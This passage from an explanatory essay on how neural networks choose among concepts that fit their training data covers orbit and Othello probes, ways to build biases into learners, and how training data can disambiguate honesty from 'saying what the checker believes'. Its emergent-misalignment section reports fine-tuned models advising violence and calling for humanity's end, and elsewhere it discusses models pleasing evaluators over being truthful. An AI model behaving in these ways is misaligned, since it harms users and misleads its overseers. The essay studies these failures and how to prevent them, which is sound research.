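| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| All three fits | 5 of 6 | 6 of 12 |

Over pairs of distinct inputs, R-IB is 5/6 and D-IB is 1 − 6/12 = 1/2. Only the fit 1, 0, 0, 0 breaks the world model, because it separates *a* from *b*. The fit 1, 1, 1, 1 is legitimate, since both states may have received the label 1. But a model that predicted 1 for everything in every fit would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so the probe needs both numbers. With random labels, two states share a label half the time, so even a learner that knows the states perfectly gets a D-IB of about 1/2. Vafa and colleagues rescaled their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 matches an uninformative model.

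In another experiment, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets computed from the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For continuous states like this one, the probe measures how similar the model's predictions are for two inputs and compares that with the similarity for a learner given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

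The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of them, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't depend on distance. A learner given the true state as input recovered Newton's law each time. So the transformer predicted orbits very well without preferring Newtonian forces. A network with Newton's laws of motion built in, however, has recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

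In Othello, the probe also suggests that a model prefers the concept "which moves are legal now" to "what is on the board". A pretrained transformer's top choice of move was legal about 90 percent of the time, but its rescaled scores were 0.703 for R-IB and 0.624 for D-IB, compared with 0.708 and 0.843 for the same architecture without pretraining. Learning to predict moves had therefore made the network worse at telling boards apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the models treated two different boards more alike when both allowed the same next moves. To predict legal moves, a model needs to represent only which moves are legal now, not the whole board.

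To try the probe on honesty, testers would need people to agree on which cases belong together, such as the same lie worded two ways, but they would not need a full definition of honesty.

### Narrow bad examples, broad bad behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Some advised violence as a way to make money quickly, and others called for the end of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples fit both "write insecure code", which most people would have expected the model to learn, and "do harm, whatever the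 subject". Unrelated questions serve as disambiguating examples.

Fine-tuned models often still give aligned answers to most questions, but the rate of misaligned answers varies widely with the model and the data. Betley and colleagues reported a rate of 4.7 percent for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated their recipe and found that 6.6 percent of coherent answers were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised the rate from 0 to 40.7 percent. The model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, also fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent, although its training data was about money.

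Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it, so fine-tuning alone is not the cause. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores each with a single number, also produced it. A score carries far less information than a written answer, yet rewarding bad answers in one field was enough to make a model misbehave in others. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

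They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. A feature they labelled "toxic persona" had the strongest influence. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. This is good evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why training on bad car advice strengthens a general feature when a narrow change would also fit the examples.

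Soligo, Turner and colleagues addressed that question after finding that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets shared nearly the same direction of internal activity. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing this direction at every layer reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent. In 2026 they compared the efficiency and stability of the general solution with those of a narrow one. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the training data well, and stable if it still fits well after small disturbances to the weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach. On this account, the model misbehaves broadly because learning "do harm" takes a smaller change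 to the pretrained weights than learning "do harm only when the subject is money". Training the simple network of Anguita and colleagues also ends at the most efficient solution.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of each training step, would lead a model to the narrow solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice using different schedules. None gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at the same or lower training error. This supports the idea of a strong default, though they tried only one model, one dataset and one type of intervention.

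*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the view that the models acquire a general evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how close each test question was to the bad training examples in the model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act evil showed no consistent pattern like this. When Li and colleagues rewrote training data in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 percent on average.

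They also disputed the shared direction. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3 percent. Individual answers must be harder to predict than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result. But the experiments with directions are hard to reconcile with the idea that every bad dataset activates a single concept of evil.

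These accounts can overlap. A general feature may be the easiest way to fit the bad examples, while closeness to those examples determines where the feature shows up. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still open, partly because each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods.

These measurements need care. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the improvement. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 datasets on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. But they fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so some of those differences may come from the random seed.

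### Rivals nobody listed

Li and colleagues say emergent misalignment was discovered by accident. A tester who had considered only "write insecure code" and "write secure code" as candidate concepts would have asked more programming questions and missed the misalignment. Si and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, because they tested only features they had picked by hand.

A test with two concepts and two possible answers can conceal a third concept. Suppose testers want to know whether a model is honest or says what the checker will believe. They ask questions on which the checker is mistaken, and the model gives the true answer 95 percent of the time. It may have learned to be honest, or to repeat what is in reference books. If the testers took their correct answers from reference books, these two concepts give the same answer to every test question, and a model that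 learned either one would be scored as honest. The concepts give different answers only on questions that the books get wrong or don't cover.

Teney and colleagues developed a way to find some of the missing rival concepts automatically. They train several models on the same data and penalise any two that react to the same small changes in an input, which forces the models to use different features. A second penalty discourages the models from reacting to changes that never occur in natural images. On a visual question-answering task, this produced three models that gave identical answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the image. Even if people can't put a model's rule into words, they can look for inputs on which the models disagree and use those as new disambiguating examples. The method has been shown to work on image tasks, but it can't prove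 that a list of rivals is complete. Choosing among the models also requires information that the training data lacks, such as an expert's judgement or a labelled set of out-of-distribution cases.

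## Building the preference into the learner

If a test shows that a model prefers a rival concept, developers can keep the training data and change the learner. They can limit what the network sees, give it starting weights that favour a certain kind of concept, or penalise the unwanted concept during training. Each method requires some knowledge of the intended concept. Nobody can define honesty, so when honesty is the intended concept, it matters how much knowledge each method needs and what kind.

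### Ellipses or forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly but did not learn Newton's law of gravitation. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced this failure to how the transformer receives and uses positions, and made three changes.

For the original transformer, Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, represented by 768 numbers that started out random. At the beginning of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than bins on opposite sides of the sun, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues tested how well it had learned this with a linear probe, which tries to recover a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The best probe for the planet's coordinates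 had an R² of about 0.86. It recovered the rough layout, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to work out from such imprecise coordinates.

More data improves the map only slowly if there are many bins. In a simpler experiment with points moving along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed this formula:

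1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

*V* is the number of bins and *D* is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions coarser. The researchers preferred to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that it has the map from the start.

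This solution caused a new problem: errors grew when the model predicted a whole orbit, because it had to use its own predictions as inputs. A small error produces an input slightly unlike the training data, which leads to a larger error at the next step. Bins limit this growth in error because they round every prediction to one of a fixed set of positions. With ordinary numbers, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the model learned to recover from errors. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of data they tried. Without noise, bins could do better when there was plenty of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues chose them.

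The model still didn't learn Newton's law. Instead it learned something closer to the earlier law of Johannes Kepler, that planets move in ellipses. A model that can see 100 past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Newton's law leads to a different method. For a short time step Δ*t*, a standard approximation gives the next position as:

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*²

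Here *r* is the planet's position and *a* is its acceleration towards the sun, which depends only on where the planet is now. The last two positions are enough to work out the planet's speed and direction, and these, together with the acceleration, are enough to predict the next position. Liu and colleagues therefore shortened the transformer's attention window, the number of past positions it can use, to two. They then probed for the force on the planet and for the shape of its ellipse.

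| Attention window | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The orbits are ambiguous examples, because both methods predict them, and the length of the window determined which method the transformer came to favour.

The probes are weaker evidence than their near-perfect scores suggest. They show that someone can read the force from the network's internal numbers, but not that the network uses it to make predictions. Force and ellipse are also closely related on these orbits, which all go around a sun of the same mass, so even the "wrong" quantity scores about 0.9. A planet that receives a sudden push would help distinguish a model that uses forces from one that fits ellipses. Its old positions lie on a different ellipse from its new ones, so fitting one curve to all of them would give the wrong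 answer. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

### How much the designers had to know

According to Liu and colleagues, such biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law", and this is true of the first two changes. In almost any problem about moving objects, nearby points are similar and predictions contain errors, so a designer who knew nothing about gravity could have made both changes.

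Choosing the short window required more specific knowledge. Liu and colleagues used two positions because they knew that Newton's law determines acceleration, so position and velocity are enough to predict what comes next. Someone who believed only that nature follows local rules might have tried one position, which hides the velocity, or ten. Checking the model's accuracy would not have exposed the mistake, because longer windows gave better predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. A designer who kept the most accurate model would have ended up with ellipses. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that probing requires knowing what to look for.

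The claim is still right in one sense, because choosing one window length out of 100 takes less than 7 bits of information, far less than writing out the law of gravitation. But the people who made that choice already knew the answer, and they could not have made it from the orbits or the accuracy scores.

A short window works by withholding information that the rival concept depends on. To do the same for honesty, developers would have to withhold whatever a model needs to work out what a checker will believe. This is hardly possible for a language model, because general text is full of evidence about what people believe, and the model needs much of that evidence to understand questions.

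### A prior learned by practice

A short window is a hard limit. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, found a way to put a soft bias into a network's starting weights. They call it inductive bias distillation, and it has three steps:

1. Write the preference down as a Bayesian model, which gives every possible concept a prior weight.
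2. Draw many concepts at random from this prior and generate examples of each.
3. Have a network practise learning these concepts until its starting weights make new concepts of the same kind easy to learn.

The concepts in their study were formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One rule requires an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B, so ACF and ACCB belong to the language. The researchers listed a few building blocks for these rules, such as "one thing after another", "either of these" and "one or more copies", and their prior gave more weight to languages that need fewer blocks.

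The third step is meta-learning. In each round, a program copies the network, trains the copy on some strings from one language and tests it on other strings from the same language. It then uses the copy's mistakes to adjust the original network's starting weights, so that a new copy would learn that language better. The program keeps only these adjusted weights and discards the trained copy, which ordinary training would keep.

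McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 languages left out of the practice rounds, with training sets of between one and 10,000 strings. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program that searches through explicit rules. The network with the distilled prior needed almost as few examples as the Bayesian program. It had the same architecture as the ordinary network and learned each new language in the same way, so it needed fewer examples only because of its starting weights. It was also much faster than the Bayesian program, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with between a minute and seven days.

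The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. With all the data, the prior barely lowered perplexity, from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped most when small networks saw only 1/32 of the data, lowering perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. Large networks with very little data gained hardly anything, so the benefit did not always shrink as data grew. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that a large network needs a certain amount of English to adapt a prior built for strings of letters.

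The prior also helped most with the patterns it encoded, so a bias towards one kind of structure does not help with every kind of pattern. One of the prior's building blocks allows unlimited repetition, and the network that had it generally did better on sentences such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". When the researchers removed such sentences from one of their grammar tests, the two networks scored almost the same, 0.733 and 0.732.

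The method has a practical limitation for work with language models. McCoy and Griffiths used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, and found that transformers took on the prior less well. Their attempt to replace the practice rounds with ordinary pretraining also did not work well.

The designers needed to know a set of building blocks from which languages like the 56 test languages can be put together briefly, but they didn't need to know the test languages themselves. For honesty, they would have to write a program that generates concepts at random and fairly often produces honesty or something close to it. A general preference for short descriptions would not be enough, because "the statement is true" and "the checker believes the statement" are about equally short. The prior would have to contain some further reason to favour the first.

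### Borrowing the prior from people

Designers who can't write down a prior may be able to copy it from people who have it. Kumar, Correa and colleagues tried this in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (2022), using 4 by 4 boards whose tiles were each red or white. People find some of the 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible boards much more natural than others.

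To find out which, the researchers covered one tile of a board and asked a participant what colour it should be if a very simple rule had generated the board. They passed the completed board to another participant with a different tile covered, and so on. Boards that people find natural turn up often in such a chain, and the researchers kept the 500 most frequent. To make a control set, they trained a network to guess a covered tile on the human boards, which it did with more than 99 percent accuracy, and then used it to generate boards by the same procedure. The control boards had similar statistics but did not reflect the human sense of a simple pattern.

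An agent then had to uncover all the red tiles on a hidden board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human boards than on the control boards, but an agent trained only on human boards did better on the control boards. Examples chosen by people were therefore not enough to give the agent a human bias.

Kumar and colleagues next gave the agent a second task during training. While it played, it also had to predict a description of the hidden board, which the researchers had converted into a list of numbers. They compared four kinds of description:

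| What the agent also predicted | Example or content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions written by people | "like an uneven U shape" | Better on human boards, as people are |
| Automatic descriptions | A list of the row and column of every red tile | Better on control boards |
| Programs with reusable parts | Drawing commands, including routines found in earlier programs | Better on human boards, as people are |
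| Programs without reusable parts | Basic drawing commands only | No significant difference |

The agent trained with human descriptions was also worse on control boards than the agent without a second task, so it had acquired a particular bias and not just more skill. An agent that had to predict the tiles themselves improved on the human boards but did about equally well on both sets. The helpful descriptions and programs both compress a board using abstract ideas such as lines and shapes. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this abstraction carries the human bias.

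This method requires less explicit knowledge than inductive bias distillation. Nobody had to define what makes a pattern natural, because the people who described the boards used that knowledge without stating it. The researchers had to choose the drawing commands for the programs by hand, and they note that each new subject would need its own set. Descriptions don't have this problem, but each board needed nine to twelve of them, and collecting enough could become impractical where there are many more possible situations.

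The study is encouraging for teaching honesty because people can describe why a case is dishonest even though they can't define dishonesty. But the researchers could check the result only because they had two sets of boards on which a human bias and a machine bias lead to different scores. The people who describe honest and dishonest statements also have some mistaken beliefs. If they call a false statement honest because they think it is true, their descriptions also support the rival concept.

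### Penalising a concept during fine-tuning

Developers may instead want to stop fine-tuning from strengthening a concept that a language model already has. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes chosen directions from the model's internal activations during fine-tuning to change how the model generalises out of distribution. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) introduces a milder constraint that leaves the unwanted features in place and penalises the model for strengthening them.

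They tested it on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice about one subject leads to bad behaviour on others. They fine-tuned their main model, a Llama with 8 billion weights, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The goal was a model that still gave bad financial advice but behaved well otherwise. Such a model would not be wanted in practice, but the test is strict because the intended concept ("give bad advice about money") overlaps heavily with the rival ("do harm, whatever the subject").

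To find the features to penalise, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned a copy of the model without the constraint, which made it misaligned. They compared its internal features with those of the original model on 44 test prompts and listed the ones that had changed most. They then tested whether strengthening a feature made the original model misbehave and whether reversing the change made the misaligned copy behave better. They chose 20 of the features that passed both tests.

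During the real fine-tuning, they ran a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. Whenever one of the 20 features moved further in the harmful direction than in the frozen copy, they added the square of the difference to the training error:

total error = fine-tuning error + λ × penalty

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the constraint. With λ at zero, 40 percent of answers to a separate set of prompts were misaligned. With λ at 1,000 the rate was 21 percent, and at 100,000 it was 2.8 percent, though 12 percent of the answers were then incoherent. Most of this side effect disappeared when the researchers also froze the layers after the one they were constraining. Misalignment then fell from 38 to 3 percent while incoherence stayed near its original level.

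Penalising the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment for six other datasets, including bad legal advice and insecure code. At one setting of λ, misalignment fell by 93 percent on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models gave the intended bad advice only about 4 percent less often. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, had little or only partial effect. These results suggest that different bad datasets cause misalignment at least partly through the same mechanism. They are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that medical advice and insecure code push a model in unrelated directions, although the two studies used different methods.

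When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for several more passes through the dataset, misalignment gradually returned despite the constraint, even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. But when they replaced the constrained layer's activations with the original model's during generation, the misalignment vanished. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer, probably in features that were not on the penalised list. A new search found more such features, and penalising both sets kept the misalignment rate lower.

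This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. The penalty makes one route to "do harm" harder, so for a while the narrow solution is the easier way to fit the examples. With enough training, the model reaches the general solution by another route.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed a model that had already learned the rival concept, prompts that reveal the difference, and judges that recognise bad answers (they used two other language models). They did not have to define harm. The prompts are disambiguating examples, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu used them to select features, and 44 were enough. Developers who can collect only a few dozen cases where a checker is known to be wrong might benefit more from using them this way than from adding them to thousands of ambiguous examples. The method needs a model that has learned the rival concept, so it can't help with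 one that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing where a concept goes

Searching for features after training takes a lot of work and may miss some. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead decided in advance where the network should represent a concept. The concept was red, and the networks were small autoencoders, which compressed each input colour to a few numbers and then reconstructed it.

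Each network had to represent a colour as a direction in a space of four or five dimensions. One extra term in the training error kept the colours from crowding together. Another applied only to samples with the label "red" and pulled them towards a chosen direction:

anchor penalty = 1 − *z* · *v*

*z* is the network's representation of the colour and *v* is the chosen direction, both of length 1. The penalty is zero when they point the same way. On average, 83 of 96,064 training samples had the label, or about 0.09 percent, and the labels were noisy. This was enough because similar colours tend to end up close together, so moving the labelled reds towards *v* also moved the unlabelled reds.

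Fraser and Wielopolski could then remove red by subtracting its direction from the network's internal activity, without having to search for that direction. Pure red came out as dark grey, while lime, cyan and purple were unaffected. They repeated the training with 60 random seeds, and the effect was consistently limited to colours similar to red.

Permanent deletion was less reliable. When the researchers set the weights for the red dimension to zero, the network lost cyan as well, because nothing had kept other colours out of that dimension. In a summary presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Fraser and Wielopolski report that a colour's similarity to red explained only 37 percent of the variation in the damage. They fixed the problem by pushing all samples away from the red dimension early in training and letting the labelled reds back in later. Similarity to red then explained 98 percent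 of the variation in the best of the 60 networks and 86 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the result still depended a good deal on the seed.

Colour is about the easiest case, because people can easily tell which samples are red and similarity between colours is simple to measure. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that language may require a larger share of the samples to be labelled, and they don't know whether a transformer would route information around an anchored direction. Anchoring many concepts at once may also make training difficult.

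A more basic difficulty with honesty is that the labels have to distinguish it from rival concepts. Suppose developers label 83 honest statements and the checker believes all of them. The anchor then pulls "honest" and "what the checker believes" towards the same direction. The developers would know exactly where the network represents the concept, but not whether that concept is honesty or what the checker believes.

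### Does scale make built-in bias unnecessary?

Many researchers doubt that building in a bias is worth the effort. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. If he is right, a hand-built bias helps while data and computing power are scarce but becomes a hindrance once they are plentiful.

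Symmetry is a clean test because designers can either build it into a network or let the network learn it. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms. An equivariant network has this rule built into its architecture, so its predictions always rotate with the molecule. An ordinary network has to learn the rule from examples. Developers can help by adding rotated copies of the training examples, a form of data augmentation.

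In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move and collide. They varied the amount of distinct training data from about 2 million to 200 billion tokens (each token is one face of an object) while keeping the amount of compute the same. The equivariant network needed less data than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap if the ordinary network went through the data enough times.

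When data was practically unlimited and the researchers varied the computing budget, however, the equivariant network was more accurate at every budget they tried, over a thousandfold range, and its advantage stayed about the same. But they measured budgets by a theoretical count of operations, and two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in actual training time. Their equivariant network was among those that used the hardware less efficiently, so its practical advantage may be smaller.

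Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecules to predict energies and forces. When data is the limiting factor, the error of each network follows a power law:

error ≈ *B* × *D*^(−β)

*D* is the amount of data, *B* is a constant, and β (beta) determines how quickly more data reduces the error. The last column of the table follows from β.

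| Network | How it handles rotation | β | Tenfold data divides the error by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from data | 0.31 | 2.0 |
| EGNN | Built in, using simple arrows | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric quantities | 0.75 | 5.6 |

With a hundred times as much data, the unconstrained network's error falls by a factor of about 4 and eSEN's by a factor of about 32. The ranking was the same when the researchers compared computing power, including when they measured it in hours of actual training, which partly addresses the concern about theoretical operation counts.

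Attempts to teach the symmetry did not have the same effect. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a penalty for predictions that failed to rotate correctly, using five rotated copies of each molecule. Training then took six times as much computation, and the error fell no faster as computing power increased. They also trained networks on 1 percent of the data, repeated 100 times. The unconstrained network eventually overfitted, learning peculiarities of those particular molecules. Augmentation prevented this and restored its normal rate of improvement, but eSEN's lead continued to grow.

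The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so we can't attribute the whole difference in β to it. The best evidence on this point comes from eSEN alone, which improved faster with added computing power when the researchers let it use more detailed geometric quantities. The two studies also found different results on whether the advantage grows or stays constant, perhaps because they used different tasks and architectures. Both studies were done on academic budgets, and Brehmer and colleagues note that the makers of prominent models for protein folding and molecular shapes found no benefit in built-in symmetry and left it out.

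This evidence is enough to reject the general claim that scale makes built-in bias useless. It supports the narrower conclusion that a bias can keep helping at large scale if it is exactly right and the network can apply it efficiently. The rule for rotation meets the first condition, since physicists can state it in one line and it holds for every molecule, but no comparable rule is known for honesty.

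Scaling up also can't answer the question from the orbit experiment, because both symmetry studies measured errors on new cases of the same kind as the training cases. In the orbit experiment, the transformer with the long window did better on that measure than the one that computed forces.

Developers might still be able to use a kind of symmetry, because whether a statement is honest doesn't depend on the listener's opinions. They could penalise a model whose factual answers change when the user expresses a different view, and they wouldn't need to know which answer is true. This would discourage the concept "say what this user believes" but not "say what most checkers believe", because a model that had learned the second concept would give every user the same answer.

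## Choosing and shaping the training data

Nearly all the honesty examples that a checker can label with confidence are ambiguous. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) makes the general claim that more data from the same distribution cannot stop a network from relying on a misleading feature. This is right if the distribution contains no disambiguating examples, but if it contains even a few, the amount of data does matter.

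### Quantity against coverage

Suppose that a share *p* of examples is disambiguating. The chance of at least one among *m* random examples is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If *p* is 0.1 percent, the chance is 26 percent for 300 examples and 95 percent for 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/*p* examples. If *p* is zero, the chance is zero however large *m* is.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each situation. In one dataset, 90 percent of the correct answers to questions about documents include an irrelevant date, so a model may learn that a date makes an answer correct. More data of this kind would include more correct answers without a date, which contradict that rule. In the other dataset, every maths problem has an answer between 1 and 5, so more data of the same kind would never contradict the rule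 "only guess from 1 to 5".

One disambiguating example may still not be enough. In the sample-size bound, it eliminates a rival rule, but a network can learn the rival and treat the example as an exception, as in "say what the checker will believe, except about this one bridge". A learner that favours short descriptions will keep the rival until the rival and its exceptions together take more bits to describe than the intended rule. Picking out one case among a million takes about 20 bits, so if honesty took 200 bits more to describe than the rival (an invented figure), the two descriptions would be equally long at ten exceptions. This is why more data can keep helping after the first disambiguating example.

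For honesty, even this is too optimistic, because the checker usually supplies the labels. When the checker is mistaken, the example is disambiguating but its wrong label is evidence for the rival concept. Collecting ten times as many examples also brings ten times as much of this misleading evidence, so *p* in the formula has to count only disambiguating examples with correct labels.

### Moving the coin

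The reward in the coin game is always right, so its designers only have to decide how many levels to alter. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on the test levels, and higher shares helped more. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) put the coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agent then went for coins in every part of the level. So the training range doesn't have to include every place where the coin might be. In a maze, however, when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near one corner, it kept using the location as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

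Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried shares of disambiguating levels from 0.001 to 10 percent in three small maze games. With randomly drawn levels, the agent needed a share of about 10 percent in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third to learn the intended goal. They also proved that training can still produce an agent with the wrong goal if the share is small enough. Suppose the reward on every level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of levels is disambiguating. An agent that always pursues the rival goal does perfectly on the ambiguous levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best possible average can therefore end at this agent whenever α is no larger than ε. This result holds for any total number of levels.

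Their remedy is to choose levels by regret:

regret = highest possible reward on the level − the agent's reward on it

Suppose a mouse always runs to the top left corner of its maze. If the cheese is there, the mouse scores 1 out of a possible 1 and its regret is 0. If the cheese is somewhere else the mouse could reach, it scores 0 out of 1 and its regret is 1. If walls enclose the cheese completely, the best possible score is 0, so the regret is also 0. A search for levels with low scores would keep selecting these impossible levels, but a search for levels with high regret would not.

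In minimax regret training, a second program searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An ideal agent that sees the whole level has no regret on any level. If training reduces the highest regret on any level to ε, the average regret on any mixture of levels is at most ε, even if every level in the mixture is disambiguating. This guarantee holds however rare disambiguating levels were at the start.

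Real search programs fall short of the ideal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one that stores the high-regret levels it finds and another that also edits them. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, both succeeded when 1 percent of levels were disambiguating, whereas random sampling needed 10 percent. When the researchers gave the editing program the true maximum reward for each level, it succeeded at every nonzero share they tried in all three games. With no disambiguating levels to start from, it could succeed only if its edits could turn an ambiguous level into a disambiguating one.

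The highest possible reward is usually unknown, so the program has to use the best result so far on that level. This estimate failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. The agent rarely did well on the disambiguating levels, so the program underestimated the highest possible reward there and estimated little regret. The editing program did worse than random sampling. Designers who have a few known disambiguating levels can detect this failure by checking whether the search selects such levels more often than chance.

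The method needs no list of rival concepts and no labels beyond the reward, but the reward must be correct on the disambiguating levels. No such reward is available for honesty. If the reward is the checker's approval, a model that says what the checker believes has no regret on any question, while an honest model has high regret exactly where the checker is mistaken. The search would find those questions, and training on them would remove the model's honesty.

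### Changing only the feature that matters

When no program can generate new cases, people can edit existing ones. The editors are supposed to change as little as possible, and researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowd workers revised film reviews to reverse the verdict. One worker changed "not all of the story makes full sense" to "some of the story makes sense". The final datasets include revisions from 518 workers, but for 60 of the reviews the researchers approved none of the attempts.

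The two reviews in such a pair have nearly the same length, cast and plot but opposite labels, so these features can't explain why the labels differ. The editor doesn't have to list the features in advance. *Learning What Makes a Difference* also uses the pairs during training, by adding a term that steers the model to be sensitive to whatever changed within each pair.

Results for edited training data are mixed. *CoBA* (2025) cites three studies in which it reduced reliance on misleading features. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested it on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The edited examples improved generalization only as much as the same number of ordinary new examples, and they could make models less robust to hard cases written to test them. If an edit takes a worker about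 as long as a new example, there is no clear reason to pay for edits. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of word sequences, so much of it may have come from new wording and little from pairing each edited example with its original.

This would also explain why looser edits can work better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model made freer changes to film reviews, and its versions beat crowd workers' edits on most out-of-distribution tests, though the crowd workers' edits did better when the test cases were human edits. Machine-made edits also reduce the labeling needed. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) describes 20,892 generated examples that pair images with captions. Removing the ones that people judged wrong hardly changed the results.

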